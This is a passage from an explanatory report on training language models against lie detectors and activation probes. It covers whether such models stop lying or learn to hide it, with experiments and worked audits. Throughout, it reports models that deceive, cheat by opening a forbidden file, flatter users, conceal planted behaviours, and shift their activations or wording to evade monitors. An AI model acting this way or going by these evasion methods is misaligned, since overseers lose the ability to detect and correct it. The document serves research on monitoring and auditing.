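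The detector caught 99% of the dataset's lies at the threshold used for labelling, but the researchers measured the 405-billion-parameter model's 14% rate of undetected deception at a stricter threshold. They used this threshold for every model to make the comparison fair, and it caught about 80% of the dataset's lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. If it had also caught 80% of this model's lies, the model would have had to lie in 70% of its answers to reach 14%. It lied much less than that, so the detector must have caught a smaller share of its lies than of the dataset's. Some of the 14% may also be the judge's mistakes, since the judge agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

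The detector missed most spontaneous lies even before training gave models an incentive to evade it. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected deceptive answers from models before this training. They had instructed the models to deceive in most cases, but some lies came without an instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The samples of spontaneous lies were fairly small (271 and 122), and many of the lies were subtle. A few disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

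This weakens the argument from the break-even point. If a detector misses most of the lies a model tells on its own, lying could earn more reward than honesty from the start, even if the model never learns which lies escape detection. The results with the better-informed reward model still suggest that the model does learn this. In either case, a true positive rate measured on prewritten lies can greatly overstate how well the detector will work on the lies a model tells during training.

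Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to hide deception in their activations. They fitted new probes to the activations of the trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and measured undetected deception again. The results matched those of the original probes to within the variation between training runs. This is expected when training never rewards a change in the activations. However, the new probes were trained on the same kind of lies as the old ones, so they could have missed the same deceptive answers.

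The stricter judge's results suggest that the original study understated deception in the models that lied most. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector, 57.5% of answers were classed as deceptive under the original judging instructions and 74.0% under the stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28.

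### Detectors trained on different data

In DolusChat, the detector and the language model learn from the same kind of conversation. In practice, a developer may have no labelled lies for the task at hand and have to train the detector on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with MASK, a dataset of questions that put models under pressure to lie, and with TrueFalseFacts, a small collection of simple factual statements.

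The transferred detectors did not make the trained models noticeably more deceptive, because the researchers could lower the threshold until the detector caught as many lies as before. The cost was a large increase in false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these rates for detectors that caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat:

| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
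|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

At the higher rates, expensive reviewers would have to check a large share of the honest answers, which removes the main reason for using a detector.

Training the detector on other models' answers had a similar effect. When the researchers applied it to the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the honest ones at high true positive rates. They advise developers who train a model on its own answers to train the detector on that model's answers too.

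A developer can instead give every flagged answer a low reward without reviewing it. This variant needs no expensive labels once the detector exists, but it punishes honest answers flagged by mistake. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, deception rose again when the true positive rate exceeded 90%, and they suspected that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise, even with a transferred detector that flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest this is because clearly honest answers still received higher rewards on average than doubtful ones, but they did not test this explanation.

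### Probe scores as penalties and rewards

Many researchers have made a monitor's score part of the reward, which gives the model more direct feedback about the monitor than labels do. This can fail both with probes and with monitors that read text. Wong, Engels and Nanda recount that Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning and found that the model could keep cheating while its reasoning revealed less.

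Several projects with probes report success, but they differ in how well they tested for hiding. An early one concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the activations of a reward model and subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

R̂ = R − λS

Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 1.5, and a frank answer has a reward of 1.6 and a score of −1. With λ = 0.3, the flattering answer's reward becomes 1.55 and the frank answer's becomes 1.9, so the frank answer now has the higher reward.

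The researchers asked a language model to comment on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem. For each request, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged how much the user's opinion had changed the tone of the feedback. Choosing from more answers made the feedback more sycophantic under the ordinary reward and less sycophantic under the modified one.

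Papadatos and Freedman measured the behaviour without relying on the probe, so the reduction in this form of sycophancy was real. But they selected among the language model's answers instead of training it, so it could not learn to hide from the probe. They didn't test whether sycophancy persisted in forms other than the tone of the feedback.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* went further by training the model's weights. It compared supervised training with DPO and measured how much accuracy the probes lost. Unexpectedly, toxicity remained easier for probes to detect after DPO with a probe than after methods based on a separate classifier. Training against several probes at once brought little practical benefit, because a new probe trained afterwards recovered high accuracy.

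Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors. One set of probes flagged claims in the model's answer that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored the result. During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, so the model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations.

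The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction depended on using the probes after training too. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. The other 48 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, with 13 from the corrections themselves and 35 from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate.

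Prasad and colleagues checked for several kinds of hiding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged the claims, so the result did not depend on the probes' scores. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The scoring probes also worked equally well on both models' activations, although the researchers tested this in only one training run. They conclude that correcting errors was easier to learn than fooling the probe, but acknowledge that longer training might change this. Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both the training and the test.

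In a larger Goodfire study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reduce sycophancy, cheating and harmfulness. One of their main questions was whether probes would remain reliable after training. For sycophancy, they left the preference data unchanged and penalised the model during direct preference optimisation (DPO) if its preference between two answers depended on its internal representation of sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. The original probe sometimes became less accurate, but a new linear probe could still detect the concept.

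In the experiments on cheating, the original probe became much less accurate when the researchers computed gradients through it during training, even though the model had stopped cheating. It remained largely reliable when they used its score only as a number in the reward. New linear probes recovered the concept in most of the settings the researchers tested.

For harmfulness, Fel and colleagues compared a fixed probe on a frozen copy of the original model with probes updated throughout training, the approach that had worked in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The fixed probe produced less harmful models at the same level of usefulness, and harmfulness remained easier to detect in them. So a fixed probe can work better than updated ones, provided that the model in training cannot change the activations the probe reads.

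A developer who sees a behaviour disappear still has to check the probe separately. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a probe on examples of cheating from three of their own unmonitored runs, then used it as a penalty in ten new runs. It suppressed cheating in all ten. The probe's scores did not change in the three runs that repeated the original conditions. In the seven that presented the problems in a different order, its scores for the same answers were on average 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it read the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. That drop was about as large as the one they measured in runs where a less specialised probe had failed to stop the cheating.

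## Does the image precedent predict what language models will do?

Training against lie detectors and probes has produced both removal and hiding, so the image precedent fails as a flat prediction that language models will hide. It works better as an argument with four premises:

1. The model in training influences the test that scores it.
2. Some version of the model satisfies the test and keeps the fault.
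3. Training can reach that version.
4. The test in use cannot distinguish that version from one without the fault.

All four premises held for the image classifiers that collapsed under FGSM training. If they also hold for a language model trained against a monitor, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour, and a falling monitor score would not reveal this. Hiding would still not be certain, because the model could also lower the score by ceasing to misbehave.

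### Influence over the test

A language model can change the output of a probe that reads its activations, much as an image classifier can weaken FGSM. The best objection to this comparison is that developers can instead run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did with their reward probes. Their employer, Goodfire, says this lets it scale up training "without the student learning to evade our monitors".

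With a frozen copy, the model in training can't influence the detector through its own activations, but it still writes the text that the copy processes. Image classifiers don't choose their pictures, so when ensemble adversarial training took examples from fixed networks, the classifier in training could not change them. A language model that learns from its own answers always has some influence over its test, which disappears completely only when the answers come from a fixed dataset, as in DPO. This influence matters in practice. Cundy and Gleave's detector used activations from a frozen model, but their GRPO-trained models still learned to tell lies that it missed.

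### A version that passes and keeps the fault

The degenerate minimum is such a version for FGSM training. Rotating two activations by a quarter turn produces another for a probe, because the model gives the same answers but the old probe flags nothing.

However, the quarter turn defeats only one fixed linear probe. A model that lies must keep some signal that leads its later layers to produce the false statement, so a developer who keeps finding and blocking that signal might leave the model no way to carry it. Fel and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a small network that predicted a label from several legitimate features and one unwanted feature. They deleted the direction in a layer's activations from which the unwanted feature could be read. Every K training steps, they located the feature's current direction and deleted that instead.

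When K was 20 or more, the network rebuilt the unwanted feature along a new direction between deletions, and a linear probe could read it easily. When K was 10 or less, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network was still using the feature, since its accuracy after a fresh deletion was 80% and it could have reached at most 65.2% without the feature.

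The network had learned to store roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a legitimate one. Suppose the unwanted feature u and the legitimate feature c are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The product uc is +1 half the time whatever the value of u, so a probe given only uc can't predict u better than chance. But a later layer that also has c can recover u by multiplying uc by c, because c² = 1.

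This result comes from a single run of a toy network, and deleting a direction is a harsher intervention than penalising a score. When researchers trained real language models against repeatedly updated probes, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness. So a network that evades an updated linear probe can exist, but nobody has shown that training against a monitor produces one in a large language model.

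### The gradient of a reward that includes a monitor

Whether training can reach such a version depends on how it uses the monitor's score. Suppose a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x and earns a task reward r(x, y). The developer subtracts the monitor's score m, multiplied by a price λ. The monitor reads a_θ(x, y), the activations that the model computes for that prompt and answer. The net reward and its expected value are

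R_θ(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · m(a_θ(x, y))

J(θ) = Σ over y of π_θ(y|x) · R_θ(x, y)

The parameters affect J in two ways, through the probability of each answer and through the activations. By the product rule,

∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y|x) · R_θ(x, y) + Σ π_θ(y|x) · ∇R_θ(x, y)

For a given answer, the task reward doesn't depend on θ, so ∇R_θ is just −λ∇m. Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, both sums become averages over the model's own answers:

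∇J = E[ R_θ(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] − λ · E[ ∇m(a_θ(x, y)) ]

The average that contains ∇log π is the output term, which makes answers with high rewards more probable. The average that contains ∇m is the activation term, which lowers the monitor's score for an answer the model already gives. Fel and colleagues split the gradient in the same way.

Standard policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, use only the output term. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, gives a formula in which the reward multiplies ∇log π. This formula is exact for an ordinary reward, which depends on what the model does and not directly on its parameters. It omits part of the true gradient when the reward is computed from the model's own activations.

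Suppose a model lies with probability 0.4 and λ is 1. A lie has a task reward of 1 and a monitor score of 0.8, and an honest answer has a task reward of 0.6 and a score of 0.1. The net rewards are 0.2 for lying and 0.5 for honesty, so the output term makes lying rarer. Suppose also that a parameter b moves the activations of lies towards the honest side of the probe without changing the probability of any answer. The output term for b is zero because log π doesn't depend on b. The activation term is not zero, so a developer who includes it trains the model to increase b. Once the lie's score has fallen to 0.1, its net reward is 0.9, and the output term makes lying more common.

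### Three ways to use a probe in training

If the developer backpropagates through the probe, training uses both terms. If the developer uses the probe's score only as a number in the reward, training omits the activation term, but the score still comes from the current model and can change as training proceeds. If the probe reads a frozen copy, its score doesn't depend on θ, so the activation term is zero and the output term is the whole gradient. In the terms of the image work, a probe used only in the reward is decoupled from the model within each update, while a probe on a frozen copy is decoupled throughout training.

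Fel and colleagues compared these arrangements in two sets of experiments. In the first, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Ordinary GRPO training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. All three arrangements nearly eliminated the cheating. In the second, the researchers trained two models to give fewer harmful answers.

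To see how the activations had changed, the researchers ran the same stored texts through the models before and after training and applied the original probe each time. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Use of the probe | Terms in the update | Original probe after training on the number task (balanced accuracy, 0.98 before) | Original probe after training on harmfulness (AUROC, 0.87 before) |
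|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the probe | Output and activation | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Score of the current model, in the reward only | Output | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Score of a frozen model, in the reward only | Output (activation term is zero) | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |

The researchers also added the activation term, a penalty from a fixed probe on the trained model's own activations, to a run that had worked without it. That run used a frozen copy to score harmfulness. With this term, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 for Mistral 7B, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B. The harmfulness results rest on one run per setting, but they agree with those from the number task, whose figures average three runs. Together they are good evidence that the gradient through the probe causes most of the drop in the probe's performance.

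### Whether omitting the activation term protects the representation

The case for protection is that reinforcement learning compares answers. For a given model, the same text always produces the same activations and the same score, so the algorithm never compares two ways of representing one answer. The quarter turn changes no answer's probability, so the output term does not push the model towards it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, an essay reviewing the research on training with internals, calls this the difference between direct and indirect pressure. A probe in the reward can make an answer rarer, but it does not directly teach the model to give the same answer with different activations.

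Critics reply that no parameter of a real network behaves like b. The same weights produce both the activations and the answers, so training that changes the answers also moves the activations. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) derives the gradient of the expected reward with respect to a hidden activation h, which amounts to

∂J/∂h = E[ R · ∂log π(y|x) / ∂h ]

The output term therefore changes the activations through their effect on the answers. If an update that favours some rewarded answer happens to lower the probe's score for lies, lies receive more reward at the next update, and training reinforces them. This can happen without any gradient passing through the probe.

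The link between weights and answers can also help the developer. In the earlier two-activation example, the model lies when 2a₁ − a₂ is positive, and the probe reads a₁. Making a lie less probable lowers a₁, so the probe's score falls because the model is less likely to lie. Shared weights are a problem only when the activations change so that the score falls but the model still lies.

Activations move under ordinary reinforcement learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that learned to bluff on problems whose answers they could not derive, with no probe in the reward. A probe fitted to the original model used a threshold of zero, with positive scores indicating derivable problems. In ten runs from one starting model, the probe's average score after training was between +2 and +13 for underivable problems and between +22 and +27 for derivable ones. The probe would therefore have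 classed a typical underivable problem as derivable, but it still gave the two groups clearly different scores. A developer could have corrected for much of this drift by raising the threshold.

Other experiments found larger changes. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for harmful answers that a probe missed, without backpropagating through the probe. About 30% of the evasion remained when they ran identical text through the original and trained models, so that part came from changed activations. Wong, Engels and Nanda also saw signs of evasion in some runs when they used a probe only as a penalty. Leaving out the activation term removes the direct pressure to evade the probe, and this preserved most of the probe's accuracy in Fel and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that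 the probe will remain accurate.

With a frozen copy, the trained model can't raise its reward this way, because changes in its activations can't affect the score, but the activations can still change. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs with a frozen copy, the average difference between harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. A probe can separate the two groups without pointing exactly along that difference.

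The only remaining way for the model to earn an undeserved reward is through its text. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's reward by a language model's ratings of whether the output was legible and on topic, so an unreadable answer could not earn much even if it scored well on the probe. Fel and colleagues used no such ratings in their harmfulness experiments, although a KL penalty kept the model close to a reference model. After long training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy rated as harmless.

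### Telling removal from hiding

In the image case, the fourth premise was true only of the test used in training. FGSM could not distinguish a robust network from a collapsed one, but PGD could. Developers of language models can also use a second test, and Fel and colleagues argue that the forms of hiding they found are all detectable. They propose five levels of monitoring, each allowing more change to the original probe: reusing it, refitting it as a linear probe, replacing it with a nonlinear probe, moving it to another layer, or using a different model. A refitted linear probe detects a concept that has moved to a new direction, and a nonlinear probe detects one stored as a product.

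In one of their long runs, which backpropagated through the probe, activations grew until many tokens exceeded a size limit above which the training excluded them. The penalty no longer applied to those tokens, so the training loss was not enough to judge the result, since it could be low because activations had passed the limit. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, which means it usually rated safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Refitted linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

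However, a second test may miss the same things as the first. Fel and colleagues do not claim to have found every form of hiding, and they suggest that a model might spread a concept across layers or tokens. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* warns that two monitors may both miss the same misbehaviour from the start, or that training against one may also damage the other. For deception, even the second test relies on someone's judgement of what counts as a lie.

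### Where the two cases differ

An image defence is meant to work on a precisely defined set of inputs, all those within ε of a picture. One counterexample shows that it fails, and for some networks a verifier can prove that it works. Developers cannot define such a set for deception, because they cannot list every situation in which a model might deceive or measure how far it has departed from honesty. This makes claims about whether language models will hide harder to settle, though it does not make hiding more or less likely. Researchers discovered that image defences were failing by testing exact claims, so a language model that hides could go undetected for longer.

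Evasion can be harder for training to find in a language model than in an image classifier, which favours the developer. Gradients through an image network can lead training directly towards a version on which the attack fails. In reinforcement learning without the activation term, a language model must write an evasive answer before training can reinforce it. If an evasive lie appears once in 20,000 answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers will produce about five, and the chance of producing none is below 1%. If the lie appears once in a million answers, the chance of producing none is about 90%.

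A single undetected lie can noticeably affect training. Under the rewards in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a group of seven honest answers and one undetected lie has an average reward of 1.125. The lie earns 2, which is above the average, so GRPO makes it more probable. If the penalty rises smoothly with the monitor's score, the model also doesn't have to produce a complete evasion by chance, because a lie that looks slightly less suspicious earns slightly more and training can move towards evasion in small steps. The need to explore therefore protects most when the monitor misses very few lies, the penalty gives no credit for partial evasion and the run is short. Goodfire's run with a frozen copy took about 360 updates, so it is weak evidence about much longer training.

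Honesty is also often easier for a language model to learn than robustness is for an image classifier. Robustness is so hard to learn that a classifier that only defeats FGSM can have a much lower training loss than a robust one. In the number task, by contrast, the target was always the lowest value in a range stated in the prompt, so a model could earn the full reward without opening the forbidden file. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* makes the same point about Prasad and colleagues' system, since a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Gupta and Jenner's models, however, had no honest way to earn a high reward, because they were rewarded for the behaviour that the probe detected.

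This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Removal has been most common where the honest answer received nearly as much reward as the dishonest one. The image precedent is a better guide where honesty receives much less reward, for example when a model cannot solve a problem but could falsely report that it has.

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD did produce robustness that later attacks confirmed, and researchers built most of the subsequent progress on it. So the image record supports training on a test that the model cannot easily weaken and then checking the result with stronger tests, rather than never training on a test.

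For language models, however, the equivalent of PGD is unclear. PGD searches for the worst input within a defined limit, whereas a probe doesn't search. The nearest equivalent is updating the probe during training, but the evidence is mixed. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, a fixed probe on a frozen copy of the model did better than updated probes. The type of probe may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* notes that in Gupta and Jenner's experiments, models learned to evade ordinary linear probes but not probes that used attention or the highest score of any token.

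### Arguments for and against training on internals

The best-known case against the practice is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). It argues that developers should train an AI only on its output, and not on what they learn by analysing how it produced that output. Developers need this analysis to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. The rule covers written reasoning as well as activations. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier form of the argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this line and accepts the practice only under certain conditions.

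Both arguments concern what a developer stands to lose. Even if training on a monitor usually removes the misbehaviour, the developer may be unable to recognise the cases where it doesn't. The rule is therefore reasonable for a developer with only one good monitor. It is less persuasive for one who can train a fresh probe afterwards, and it does not distinguish between using a probe on a frozen copy and backpropagating through the current model.

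Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defends this research in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026). All training rewards some proxy for what developers want, so he calls a ban on internal proxies alone "an isolated demand for rigor". Internals might also help specify things that behaviour cannot show, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched.

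Nanda expects gradient descent to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If the only way to do well on a task is to break the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust. If a good alternative exists, breaking the monitor only has to be harder than learning that alternative. Nanda worries most about probes that developers retrain regularly during training, because this could make a model's representations hard for any probe to read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one later. Fel and colleagues' toy network gives this worry some support, since frequent refitting drove the unwanted feature into a nonlinear form.

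Nanda also acknowledges the value of keeping interpretability as a test set, meaning tools that developers use only to audit finished models, but doubts that today's tools are good enough for that role and does not trust any existing lie detector. This is a fair point about present tools, but it gives developers no reason to make better ones unreliable by training against them.

Participants in the discussion below Nanda's post disagreed about whether leaving out the gradient helps. One suspected that reinforcement learning could be worse than backpropagation, because backpropagating through a probe would probably defeat only that probe, while a model that learned by reinforcement to avoid triggering it might also evade others. Fel and colleagues found the opposite for the probes they tested, but their runs were fairly short. The discussion also included a reassuring precedent, the reward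 models long used in preference learning. These often consist of a linear readout from a language model's last layer, so they are a kind of probe, and using them has not obviously harmed interpretability. However, a reward model normally reads a separate model's activations, so it is more like a probe on a frozen copy than one on the model being trained.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes the most ambitious case for training with interpretability. Its central principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. For a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang, Goodfire proposes to split each update into parts with understandable meanings, keep the mathematics and discard the slang. Deleting the slang's direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire concedes that naive training against a probe fails for the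 same reason, but reports that probes on a frozen copy of the model have kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the test remains an independent check. Training tools must be fast because developers run them constantly, while a final audit can use slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. The company admits that this separation is limited because most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts. It also calls all such solutions hypothetical until they have been tested extensively. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, although its researchers have also published cases in which probes failed.

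*Goodfire and training on interpretability* leaves open whether choosing among parts of the gradient really differs from penalising the thoughts that a detector finds. The mechanisms differ because discarding part of an update removes the training pressure to learn something, while a penalty leaves that pressure in place and opposes it. But if the rest of the data still rewards the unwanted behaviour, training can bring it back in another way.

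*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes the middle position that developers may train on any proxy for good behaviour as long as they keep measures unlike those used in training to check the result. It credits this position to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI risks. According to the essay, probes are safer to train on than a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, because a developer can hold back probes from other layers or train new ones. If training drives the reasoning out of the text, no monitor that reads the text can recover it.

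### What the leading laboratories have said

Leading laboratories have said more in public about protecting their tests and their models' written reasoning than about training on internal monitors. In early 2026, Nanda said that developers by convention train freely on behaviour, regard training on the chain of thought as bad, and rarely bother with internals. Nanda would be "very surprised" if frontier models were trained on internals soon, because changing a highly optimised training system is so troublesome. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. These are personal views, not Google DeepMind policy.

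Anthropic's public statements mostly treat interpretability as a way to test models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed using interpretability as a test set for alignment in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In a February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic described interpretability as one part of a wider assessment and acknowledged that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to rely on them alone. It also said it had kept the assessment's data and scenarios out of training, because training on them would have made the results unreliable. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that a developer wants to use as a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its later model Claude Mythos Preview, also discusses the risk of contaminated tests.

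OpenAI's best-known contribution concerns written reasoning. Fel and colleagues cite Mowshowitz and Baker and colleagues, who ran their experiments at OpenAI, as examples of researchers who see the danger as a reason to avoid such training altogether.

A laboratory can also break its own rule by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting training affect chains of thought it had meant to leave alone. It argues that training against written reasoning or interpretability tools makes a model substantially harder to monitor, and that developers can unintentionally put pressure on a held-out measure in many ways, such as by selecting against misbehaviour the measure has revealed. A developer who changes the training data each time a probe finds deception, and keeps the version with the lowest probe score,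 is optimising against the probe even though the score never enters the reward.

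## Which robustness tests can be used on monitored language models

Most tests for gradient masking compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other. After training a language model against a monitor, a developer can similarly compare two measures of deception. If the monitor flags 2% of answers and careful reviewers find deception in 25%, the monitor is missing most of the deception, whatever the reason. The table lists seven image tests and their nearest counterparts for language models.

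| Image test | Counterpart for a monitored language model | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a stronger attack, such as PGD after FGSM | Run a stronger monitor, kept out of training, on the same answers | The training monitor is silent on lies that the held-out monitor flags | Both monitors may miss the same lies |
| Run a black-box attack, which ignores the gradients | Check the answers against ground truth, ignoring the activations | The internal monitor flags less deception than reviewers find | Reviewers may fail to recognise some deception |
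| Remove the limit on the attack, so that it should always succeed | Openly instruct the model to deceive, so that the monitor should fire | The monitor misses even overt lies | The monitor may miss lies that nobody asked for |
| Try random points within the limit | Audit randomly chosen answers | The monitor misses deception that is common enough to find by chance | Rare deception may not appear in the sample |
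| Run PGD at intervals during training | Retrain a probe on fresh labels at intervals | The activations still reveal lies that the old probe misses | The signal may be in another layer or in a form that the new probe cannot read |
| Design an attack for the finished defence | Have people write lies designed to get past the monitor | Some wordings fool the monitor | Training may find wordings that people did not try |
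| Plant an adversarial example | Plant a known deception in a copy of the model | The audit misses deception that is certain to be there | Deception that arises on its own may be harder to find |

In tests that compare two monitors, someone has to confirm that the extra cases flagged by the second monitor are deceptive, because that monitor may simply raise more false alarms.

### Held-out monitors and checks on outputs

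Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a lie detector to keep another monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted. In their experiments, even a lower threshold on the same kind of probe revealed some of the evasion.

A held-out monitor is more useful if it works differently from the one used in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a model on programming problems while a larger language model, the judge, read its answers and penalised apparent cheating. Many of the cheating answers included text that made them look legitimate. With the judge, 29% had an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each without it. The judge was slightly less accurate on answers with these features. A second judge of the same kind might be misled by the same features, whereas a probe might not.

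A program could detect cheating in that task, but no program can detect most kinds of deception. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead checks whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the model's stated beliefs. On 100 such prompts, training against continuously updated probes raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes then separated honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The honesty score did not depend on the probes, so the two results are separate evidence for removal.

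When a monitor misses some of a model's errors, the result is hard to interpret without a measurement from before training. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the monitoring system caught 56% of the false claims that an outside check found in the trained model's output. The 44% it missed doesn't show that the model learned to hide its errors, because a monitor can miss that large a share in a model that has never trained against it.

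Comparing several training runs also helps. Gomes plotted image classifiers' accuracy under FGSM against their accuracy under AutoAttack. The two rose together except in networks that masked their gradients. For each training run, a developer could plot the share of answers that the monitor flags against the share that reviewers find deceptive. A run with few flags and a lot of deception would stand out, even if the monitor misses some deception in every run.

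Random audits need no monitor, but they often miss rare deception. If reviewers find no deception in 300 randomly chosen answers, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. A service that produces a million answers a day could still give thousands of deceptive ones daily.

### Instructed and planted deception

Instructing a model to deceive is a positive control that is easy to run, because the tester knows which answers should be lies. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 instructed lies before training and 10 of 100 afterwards. The monitor no longer works on this model, so the absence of flags on ordinary prompts is little evidence that the model is honest. If it still flags 95, that is only weak evidence that it would catch uninstructed lies, because instructed lies are an easy test.

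Instructed lies may differ from spontaneous ones because the model is playing a part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model told to act as a deceptive character may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a false answer may not be a lie. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts because of how it will affect someone's beliefs. By contrast, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, with no idea what its owner will believe.

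Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Researchers could look for lies instead of deceptive intent, but Smith and colleagues expect similar difficulties, since a statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false.

Planting a deception in a model tests the whole audit rather than one monitor. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, some also trained not to confess. An AI agent with various tools tried to discover each model's hidden behaviour. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the task harder. A developer who plants deception in only one way could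 therefore badly misjudge how well an audit works.

The planted behaviour also has to be present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them. Each model had to show its planted behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. The rate also had to exceed that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Only seven models passed, so an audit that found nothing in one of the other six might have been correct.

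To test whether an audit can detect hiding, a developer needs to build a model that deceives and also evades the probe. Backpropagating through a fixed probe can produce one, as it did in the harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. An audit that cannot detect the problem in such a model is unlikely to detect it in a model whose training the developer understands less well.

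### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with a penalty from a probe, and the share of answers the probe flags falls from 30% to 2%. Reviewers check 1,000 random answers from before training and 1,000 from after. The developer also trains a new probe on other labelled answers from the trained model. For simplicity, neither probe raises false alarms.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
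|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, according to reviewers | 320 | 250 |
| Caught by the original probe | 300 | 20 |
| Caught by the retrained probe | Not applicable | 220 |

Training reduced the flagged share by 28 percentage points but reduced deception by only 7, from 32% to 25%. The other 21 points come from a rise in the original probe's obscurity, from 2 points to 23. The probe's true positive rate dropped from 94% to 8%.

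The reviewers saw only a sample, so the fall of 7 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11 points. The rise in obscurity is far too large to be due to chance.

The retrained probe catches 88% of the remaining deception, so the activations still distinguish most deceptive answers from honest ones. Its 30 misses may be ordinary errors, since the original probe missed 20 deceptive answers before training. They may also include a new form of deception, such as misleading omissions, that was rare in the new probe's training data.

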